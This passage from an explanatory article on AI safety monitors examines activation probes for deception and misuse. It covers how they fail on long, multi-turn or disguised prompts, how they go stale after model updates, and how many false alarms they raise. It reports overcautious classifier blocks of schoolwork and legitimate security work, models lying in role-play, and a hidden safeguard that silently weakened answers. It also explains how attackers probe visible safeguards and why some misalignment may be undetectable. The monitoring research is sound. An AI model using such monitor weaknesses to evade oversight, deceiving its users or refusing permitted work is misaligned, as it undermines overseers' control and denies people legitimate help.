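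The paper also gives a proof that some misalignment is undetectable. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs are determined by a secret key but look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the key. If such a function determines when a model misbehaves, no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than chance on new inputs. A predictor that did could be used to tell the function's outputs from real coin flips.

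The proof assumes that these functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that seeing inside the network does not help the probe, which Haralambiev acknowledges is a conjecture. This second assumption is strong, because a model that computes a secret signal and then acts on it may have that signal in its activations. The proof does not depend on the model being sincere, so a lying model with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as hard to detect. The experiment is very different from the case in the proof, because a search for words about weight would predict most of the hostility.

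One simple task therefore does not establish the thesis. A better test would keep the text the same and vary only the belief, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with the two denials. Their result supports the narrower claim that a lie detector can leave a statement unflagged when the model believes it. That would be correct behaviour for a lie detector, so a company worried about sincerely fanatical models would also need a monitor for harmful actions.

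### What counts as a correct alarm?

All of these error rates depend on labels that say which replies are deceptive, and researchers disagree about how to assign them. Zhang and colleagues label a report by whether it misleads the user according to the record of the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask whether the model believes what it states, and Smith and colleagues whether it is trying to mislead someone. The same case can get three different labels:

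| Case | Misleading report | Knowing falsehood | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads an error message and reports success | Yes | No | No |
| An agent deliberately leaves a failure out of its report | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model playing a stock trader lies to its fictional boss | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, 50 of them about misread messages, 30 about deliberate omissions and 20 about lies told by fictional traders in role-play. All 100 are correct if the monitor is meant to detect misleading reports, but only 20 are correct if it is meant to detect knowing falsehoods. If it is meant to detect strategic deception, 30 are correct, or 50 if role-play counts.

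The role-play cases are common because researchers often use fictional scenarios to get models to lie. In one example from Smith and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who assured the president that secret documents were safe. The model wrote stage directions about its own posture and gaze, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, getting it to say otherwise was very hard, so its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest mistake.

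Even labels that seem objective can be wrong. One part of *Liars' Bench* counts a wrong answer to a question about dangerous science as a lie if the model answers correctly when there is no pressure to withhold the information. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies. In some of those cases, the tested model may have answered honestly.

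Researchers can use a model's written reasoning to verify what it believes, but then their test includes only lies that the reasoning reveals. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A probe that does well on such a test might still miss lies that researchers can't verify.

Cooney and colleagues argue that a probe can help an investigation even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically, since investigators can check each alarm against other evidence. But a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself to another computer" requires much more reliable labels and detectors, and they conclude that current methods can't support it.

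## When the inputs or the model change

Several of the deception probes described above did well on examples like their training data and badly on other kinds of lie. Misuse monitors have the same problem. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Users can cause one by sending much longer prompts or writing in another language. A company can cause a similar problem by replacing the model, because the probe wasn't trained on the new model's activations.

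### Google's tests of cyber misuse probes

The study by Kramár and colleagues is unusually detailed about shifts in the input. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt and predict whether the prompt seeks help with a cyberattack. The training set contained about 3,200 examples, almost all of them short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The tests covered a much wider range:

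| Test data | Harmless examples | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Ordinary coding requests, many from real traffic, and hard negatives chosen by security experts | Requests for help with attacks, chosen and labelled by security experts |
| Long | Ordinary coding requests surrounded by code from software projects, over 900,000 tokens on average | Harmful requests placed before, after or within such code |
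| Multi-turn | Invented conversations about security that stay legitimate | Invented conversations that become malicious over several turns |
| Disguised | None | Short requests that hide their purpose |

The researchers also took the ordinary traffic for training and for testing from different Google products. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of short prompts, which they also used to set the threshold. The weighted error, described earlier, used weights of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a hard negative.

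The error rates below come from these test sets, not from Google's live monitors, and only some of the short harmless prompts came from real users.

### Why long prompts caused failures

The next table shows how often each monitor missed attacks and how often it flagged harmless text. A probe can have several "heads", each a separately learned way of scoring tokens.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
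|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximums after training | 0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
| Probe trained with maximums, 20 heads | 0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
| Rolling-window probe (the one selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
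| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The mean fails because the dilution described earlier is extreme at this length. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 50-token request and every other token scores −1, those 50 tokens must score about 18,000 each to bring the mean above zero.

Attention weighting avoids this on short prompts by giving important tokens more weight, but it can fail on long ones. Suppose the request's 50 tokens each have an importance value 5 higher than the rest. Among 450 other tokens, they receive 50e⁵ / (50e⁵ + 450), or 94% of the weight. Among 900,000 other tokens, they receive only 0.8%, because the weights must add up to 1 and every extra token takes a small share. If the request's tokens score +4 and the others −3, the combined score falls from 3.6 to −2.9. The paper says at one point that attention weighting causes too many alarms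 on long prompts, but in its results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts.

Maximums have the reverse problem, because the highest score tends to rise with prompt length even when the text is harmless. The 20-head probe finds the highest token score for each head and adds up the 20 results. If harmless token scores were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would typically be about 3.2 among 1,000 tokens and 4.8 among 900,000. The sum over 20 heads would rise from about 65 to 97, so a threshold chosen on short prompts would be far too low for long ones. Real token scores are not independent, but the example shows how this probe could catch every long attack and still be useless because it also flags harmless long prompts.

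The selected probe largely avoids both problems by using ten-token windows. At most nine neighbouring tokens can dilute a suspicious one, however long the prompt is, and a single stray token has less influence than it would if the probe simply took the maximum over individual tokens. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe would have missed 7.

A single summary figure can hide large failures. The attention probe missed seven out of eight long attacks, yet its weighted error was 3.53%, slightly lower than the 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that read the text. The probe scored well because the weighting favors monitors that rarely flag ordinary traffic.

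### Bad aggregation or a bad feature?

A probe can miss an attack because its token scores don't respond to the attack, or because the rule for combining the scores hides the response. The linear probe's results help separate these explanations. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe with the mean in both cases, and for the second row of the table they changed only how they combined the scores afterwards. However, they chose the best run and the threshold separately for each rule, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

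On long prompts, the new rule raised balanced accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 92%. The token scores had therefore been responding to the attacks, and the monitor had missed 99% of long attacks because it averaged those scores.

The results were similar for the disguised requests. Switching from the mean to the highest moving average reduced the share that the linear probe missed from 47.56% to 14.15%. The share of ordinary short prompts it flagged stayed at about 1%, but false alarms on short hard negatives rose from 11.41% to 16.78%.

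The multi-turn results point to a problem with the token scores themselves. The new rule caught far more attacks in these conversations, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless ones, and balanced accuracy fell from 64% to 60%. Harmless discussions of security evidently contained passages that scored about as high as passages from attacks, as would be expected if the token scores partly tracked whether the text was about security. A higher threshold might have separated the two groups better, and the rates for harmless conversations appear to come from just 61 examples.

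Probes trained differently can do better on these conversations. The selected probe had a balanced accuracy of 81%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 83%. Since Gemini also made many mistakes, some of the difficulty probably comes from the conversations or their labels.

The selected probe still missed 42.46% of disguised requests, compared with 8.58% of the undisguised short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of the disguised requests, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. The rates also depend on how the researchers weighted errors. When they gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 69.61% of disguised requests and 39.38% of multi-turn attacks.

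### Long training data and cascades

A company could instead train the monitor on long prompts, as Kramár and colleagues did with the attention probe. That probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts, so attention weighting can work on long prompts if the importance values are learned from them. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory and had to be moved in and out.

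Better-designed probes achieved similar results without training on long prompts. One came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. The search did use some long prompts to compare designs.

The two-threshold cascade described earlier combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone while referring about 8% of cases to the language model. An appendix to the paper gives that share as about 3% for the same setting, so the exact saving is unclear.

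The error bars are wide, and most of the cascade settings have overlapping 95% intervals. The intervals for probes show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the 100 training runs, while those for Gemini reflect the limited number of test prompts. In repeated resampling of the runs, the selected probe beat each of the simpler designs more than 99% of the time but beat AlphaEvolve's probe only 51% of the time. This is good evidence that probe design matters, but it does not identify a single best design.

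### Asking the model a question first

Prompted probing also brings scattered information together. The monitor appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and the probe reads the activation at the end of the question, so it doesn't need a separate rule for combining token scores.

OpenAI researchers tested this on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Asking the model a task-specific question helped most when there were few labelled examples. With more training data, the gap between ordinary probes and those that used the question narrowed.

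The researchers then trained harassment and violence probes on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, prompted probes did as well as or better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons. This is a more demanding test than comparing overall accuracy, because a method that improved familiar and unfamiliar results together would show no advantage. However, the test set for each category had only 522 passages.

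The evidence from other studies is mixed. Appending a question helped the probes in *Prompted to Discriminate* but not Anthropic's. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic trained its probes on about 70,000 prompts.

Adding the question also removes much of the compute savings of a probe, because the model has to process the passage again in a new format. A company that monitors for several kinds of harm can reduce the extra compute by putting the question after the passage, so that the model processes the passage once and only the short questions separately. The researchers found this almost as effective as also naming the category before the passage.

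### Moving a probe to another dataset or model

A change of dataset alone can make a probe perform much worse. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a text classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. On new examples from the same dataset, ordinary probes had an AUROC of 0.965 for the BeaverTails prompts and 0.886 for the Toxic-chat prompts. Probes trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other averaged only 0.783, even though the language model stayed the same.

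An ordinary probe performs even worse when copied to a different model. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have activations of the same length, so a probe for one can run on the other. But Bakker and Louizos found that such probes performed at chance, because each weight is tied to a specific number in the original model's activations.

Their solution describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The angle between activations u and v is

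angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. A request about poison might be at 40 degrees to an anchor about toxic chemicals and at 80 degrees to one about baking. If another model arranges the same texts in a similar way, the angles will be similar even though the underlying numbers are completely different. The researchers used 600 anchors for the safety tests and joined the activations from all layers before measuring the angles. A probe trained on one model's 600 angles can then run on another model without new labels.

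The transferred probes kept an average of 85% of their AUROC above chance (0.5) across the two safety datasets. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell from 0.949 on the original model to 0.864 on a new one, so 81% of the AUROC above chance remained. On Toxic-chat, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. The losses were larger in the share of unsafe answers the probes caught at a 10% false positive rate. When both the model and the dataset changed, AUROC was 0.796 in one direction and 0.651 in the other.

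Some transfers failed completely. Probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524, barely above chance, when transferred to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785, so the property was decodable there, but it was not represented in the way the transferred probes relied on.

### Why retraining makes a probe stale

Updating a model causes a milder form of the same problem. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its output, without using the probe. Suppose that, in a simplified network, training doubles one of the numbers in a layer and halves every weight that the next layer applies to it. The output stays the same, but that number now contributes twice as much to the probe's score. Real updates change many such numbers at once and also change the model's behaviour.

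Like a change of mood or role, an update can shift the scores so that the threshold is wrong even though the ranking stays intact. Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score:

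| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 95% |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

A company that checked only the AUROC would not notice anything wrong in either case.

### Probes carried across model versions

Updating a model can change how often a probe flags harmless prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes for harmful prompts, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the unchanged probes on updated versions of the models. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 tests and fell by more than half in one, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

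The largest increase occurred when the researchers took a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has not had chat training, to its chat version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But a company would normally train its probe on the chat model it already offers, so new releases of a chat model are closer to what happens in practice. The study includes four:

| Update of a chat model | False positive rate after the update, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
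|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Llama 8B, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 times | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B, 2 to 2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 times | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |

The Mistral result closely resembles the shift of −1 in the invented example. The Llama and Qwen updates also changed the standard text that the chat software puts around a prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

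Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores were enough to explain the changes in the false positive rate. They shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. In 57 of 63 tests across different layers, this estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Matching only the mean gave less accurate estimates.

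The later stages of chat training seem to matter less than the first. Across four later steps in two model families, the false positive rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for probes that detect whether a prompt is a test. Researchers trained a new probe at each training stage of two sizes of OLMo, an open model. The probe directions from the chat training stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

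As with personas, an old probe can still work when the direction has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes from four base models to chat and reasoning models trained from the same bases. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the AUROCs were high enough for the probes to be reusable, and the angle between the old and new directions was a poor guide to how well the probes worked. But on the reasoning models, the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful.

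### Lost information or a lost direction?

Fine-tuning can damage a probe's ranking of inputs as well as its threshold. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four targets on two small chat models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

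Across all updates, 57% of the tests of probes for personal information showed a drop of this size, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that the model should refuse. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrower property than harmfulness and that fine-tuning may displace its representation more easily. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have affected the activations those probes used.

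Duan found much larger falls in AUROC than Shire and Kim did, possibly because Duan tested six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. In other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11. The studies also used different data and different ways of combining tokens, so the cause is uncertain. Researchers reported in 2026 that deception probes lost accuracy outside their own domain after ordinary further training of the model.

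In most cases, the updated models still contained the information the probes were meant to detect. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly trained probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on OLMo after chat training than before it. The old probes had failed because their weights were fitted to how the version they were trained on represented the property.

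Comparing kinds of fine-tuning can also show something about what a probe learned. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety data. In the worst layer, the false positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. The safety training had shifted harmless prompts towards the side the probe classified as harmful. The results each come from a single training run, but they suggest that a misuse probe may be especially vulnerable to updates meant to make a model safer.

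Companies can sometimes repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculated a transformation that approximated the old activations from the new ones. The original probe then met Duan's standard in all 111 damaged cases, but that standard is lenient for an alarm, since the probe only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or reach 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one version and in 13 of 27 tests of the other.

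A simpler repair worked better for the threshold. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests where they reported it, the average false positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to within 2% of its target. The repair did not always restore detection. After the Mistral update from base to chat model, the share of harmful prompts flagged at the old threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. At the new threshold, it was 35.1%, so the apparent improvement had come entirely from flagging more prompts, whether harmful or harmless.

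## False positives in ordinary use

A monitor can keep the same error rates through every model update and still raise mostly false alarms, because very few exchanges are harmful.

### Why most alarms about rare misuse are false

Suppose users have 10 million exchanges with a model, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its alarms are correct.

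The same result follows from a formula for odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = odds of harm before the alarm × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Before an alarm, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alarm is strong evidence of harm because it multiplies these odds by 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800, but that raises them to only about 1 to 56. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%. If 10,000 of the exchanges were harmful instead, 64% of the alarms would be correct at the original false positive rate.

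Now add a second stage that reads every flagged exchange and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. How much it helps depends on how many harmless ones it also confirms:

| Monitor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| With a second stage that confirms 2% of harmless cases | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| With a second stage that confirms 20% of harmless cases | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

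The language model used as the second stage might rarely make mistakes on randomly chosen exchanges, but it receives only those the probe has flagged, and it is likely to flag many of these too. Developers therefore need to measure its error rate on exchanges the probe has flagged.

A flag rate on live traffic, such as the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, counts correct flags as well as false positives, so it is not a false positive rate. The first-stage monitor flags 0.0509% of all traffic, which is almost the same as its false positive rate. But if a monitor flagged 5,090 exchanges out of 10 million and all 5,090 were harmful, it would have the same flag rate and a false positive rate of zero.

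### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually broad safeguards. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for topics related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model) and frontier AI development. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. API developers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback model.

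Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for developers, call the checks deliberately conservative. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involve no switch. The remaining share, under 5%, counts all flagged sessions, including those flagged correctly. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% flag rate per session would mean that 0.26% of requests were flagged.

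*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that independent evaluators saw far more switches and refusals. Artificial Analysis recorded switches on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and the evaluators at Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions.

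Anthropic changed the safeguards several times over the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Consequence for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | A visible switch to Opus replaced hidden weakening of answers about frontier AI development | Users can see when a flag has affected them |
| 1 July | A new cybersecurity classifier | More flags during routine coding and debugging |
| Early August | A retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology-related switches in Anthropic's tests |

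The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but gives programmers more false alarms. It also reports that every model it tested, including weaker ones such as the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

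### Which of these classifiers read activations?

Like Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cybersecurity system starts with a probe that screens all traffic, and the probe's result also counts toward the final decision, according to the system card. For a public competition in which people attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, Anthropic kept the same second-stage classifier but trained a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations.

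*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes flagged prompts as never reaching Fable. This can't be literally true of the cybersecurity system, because it reads Fable's activations, which don't exist until Fable has processed the prompt. The user may still receive no answer from Fable.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers as smaller automated AI systems, trained on data based on a written constitution. This description would fit a text classifier and might also fit a cascade that starts with a probe, so a blocked biology question is not evidence about activation probes in particular.

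The later Opus 5 also has a probe that reads activations on every request and passes what it flags to a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer switches than Fable's.

### A test with exam questions

seconds0 reports a small but systematic test in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. In June 2026, seconds0 gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions, and the same questions to Opus 4.8 for comparison. Opus answered all of them.

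| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

seconds0 concludes from these results that the classifier reacts more strongly to school biology than to virology. But with only 15 questions per subject, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

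Anthropic later explained that it had intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier seems to have been good at detecting biology, which at launch was close to what Anthropic wanted, so these blocks also don't show that it misclassified schoolwork as weapons research.

The computer security result is more relevant to probes, since Anthropic has confirmed that the cybersecurity system includes one. None of the 15 exam questions was blocked, although questions on this subject use security vocabulary. On ExploitBench, where models try to build working exploits for a browser's JavaScript engine, the same safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The whole system therefore doesn't respond to security vocabulary alone. The probe might, because it could have flagged the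 exam questions and been outweighed by the second stage. With only 15 questions, a true block rate of up to 18% would also be compatible with the result.

The overall block rate in this test, 36%, depends on the mix of subjects. In biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, the classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If 3% of sessions contained one such question and nothing else triggered a flag, about 2% of sessions would be affected. Anthropic's figure of under 5% could therefore be accurate even if the classifiers block most of a biology student's questions.

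### What users' screenshots can show

Users also posted individual reports of flags on mathematics, neuroscience, papers about AI alignment and a letter-counting task that contained the word "bioweapon". Interconnects wrote that the filters appeared quite sensitive.

These examples don't show how often such flags occur, because people rarely post a screenshot of a request that went through normally. If users sent 10 million mathematics requests and the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.01% of them, there would be 1,000 genuine examples to post. The reports therefore don't conflict with the exam test, in which none of the 15 mathematics questions triggered a block.

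A screenshot of a flagged conversation may not include the text that caused the flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A virology paper in an attached folder might trigger a flag when a user asks about a theorem.

A screenshot also can't show which component was responsible for a block. If the cybersecurity system works as Anthropic describes, every block it makes starts with an alarm from the probe. But first-stage probes often have low thresholds, so that alarm may have been weak, and the second stage may have contributed most of the final score. For biology blocks, it is unclear whether a probe was involved at all.

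The reports do suggest what to test. If a letter-counting task triggered flags with "bioweapon" but not with harmless words of similar length, that would suggest the system responds to wording. Frequent flags on neuroscience questions with no dangerous application would suggest it responds to subject matter. Alignment papers often describe deception or attacks to help prevent them, so systematic flags on these papers might mean that the system fails to distinguish discussing misuse from taking part in it. Text classifiers can make all of these mistakes too, so attributing them to a probe would require the probe's own scores.

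### Security workers, biologists and safety researchers

The people most likely to trigger a flag are those whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Whether a particular flag is an error depends on what the company meant to block. After the relaunch, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests for Fable into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
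| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals perform high-risk dual-use tasks as part of their daily work. If Fable refuses to help an honest penetration tester with such a task, the classifier has done what Anthropic trained it to do, so the block wouldn't count as a false positive. It would count as one if the classifier were meant to detect malicious intent. A company could therefore report a low false positive rate while blocking a large share of legitimate security work.

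In November 2026, a software developer described one such case in a blog post, which KIberblick summarised. He had asked the coding tool Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix by changing one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, but a classifier can't detect who owns the code.

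The post received more than 500 points on Hacker News, so the complaint interested many readers, but the score doesn't show how many had the same experience. The developer didn't name the Claude model, so it is hard to judge whether the block was a mistake by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists scanning source code for vulnerabilities as permitted on Opus 5, but on Fable the same request could fall within the safety margin.

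Biologists have a similar problem. The August update let Fable answer more everyday health questions and help with more clinical work. But Anthropic still blocks much of virology, toxicology and molecular design, and does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development. Security and life-science professionals can avoid some restrictions through verification programmes, and Anthropic now also considers "account trust signals" on Opus 5 and 5.5 to reduce false positives.

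There is less evidence about safety researchers. Anthropic says the classifier for frontier AI development targets narrow areas such as distributed training systems and chip design, and should not affect most AI research. But independent evaluators are clearly affected, because when Opus answers some of the questions, they have to search separate logs to work out which model they tested.

### Refusals, switches and silent reviews

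A refusal stops the work unless the user can rephrase the request or use another tool. In seconds0's test, which used Claude Code from the command line, each block appeared as an error. seconds0 warns that one such error can halt a whole session when several agents work together. Anthropic also charges users for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories in which it reports its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity flags must therefore have had a higher false positive rate than biology flags by then.

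A switch to a weaker model matters little to the user if that model can do the task, as Opus 4.8 presumably could with most of the exam questions. The loss on difficult tasks is harder to measure. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of switching. The conversation also stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger another switch.

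In a silent review, the company lets the answer through and checks the exchange later. This doesn't delay honest users, but they lose some privacy, and a harmful answer may reach its user before the check. Spending five minutes on each of the 5,090 alarms in the earlier example would also take 424 hours of labour. Anthropic requires Fable users to let it retain prompts and outputs for 30 days, which burdens even people whom no classifier flags. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have retained its private questions.

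When the hidden safeguard that Anthropic removed in June detected work on frontier AI development, Fable gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). The safeguard's methods included modifying the prompt and steering the model's activations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry, in which one AI researcher called the plan "appalling".

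Anthropic hid the response because attackers can see after every attempt whether a visible safeguard has detected them, and can adjust their prompts until one gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to flag a wider range of prompts, which causes more false positives. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives, but called its decision to hide the response "the wrong tradeoff".

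Secrecy can also make users suspicious of answers that no monitor has affected. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects. Breunig notes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that the accusations relied on screenshots and hearsay, without full records that others could check. Anthropic had openly limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities during training, and said it did not alter related abilities while the model was in use. Breunig attributes the persistent distrust largely to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

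### The companies' case for over-flagging

A monitor can be worth using even if 98% of its alarms are false. This depends on how bad the harm is, as did the earlier choice between blocking and helping everyone who sends a request. In the example at the start of this section, blocking every flagged exchange is worthwhile if the average harm prevented is more than 56 times as bad as blocking one honest user. If switching to a weaker model is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal and prevents the same harm, the harm only has to be 5.6 times as bad as a refusal.

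That calculation justifies having the monitor, but not necessarily lowering its threshold. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, which adds 20,000 false alarms and catches 4 more harmful exchanges. The change is worthwhile only if each additional harm prevented is more than 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Help with a biological weapon could easily be that bad, but help finding a flaw that other available models can also find probably wouldn't be.

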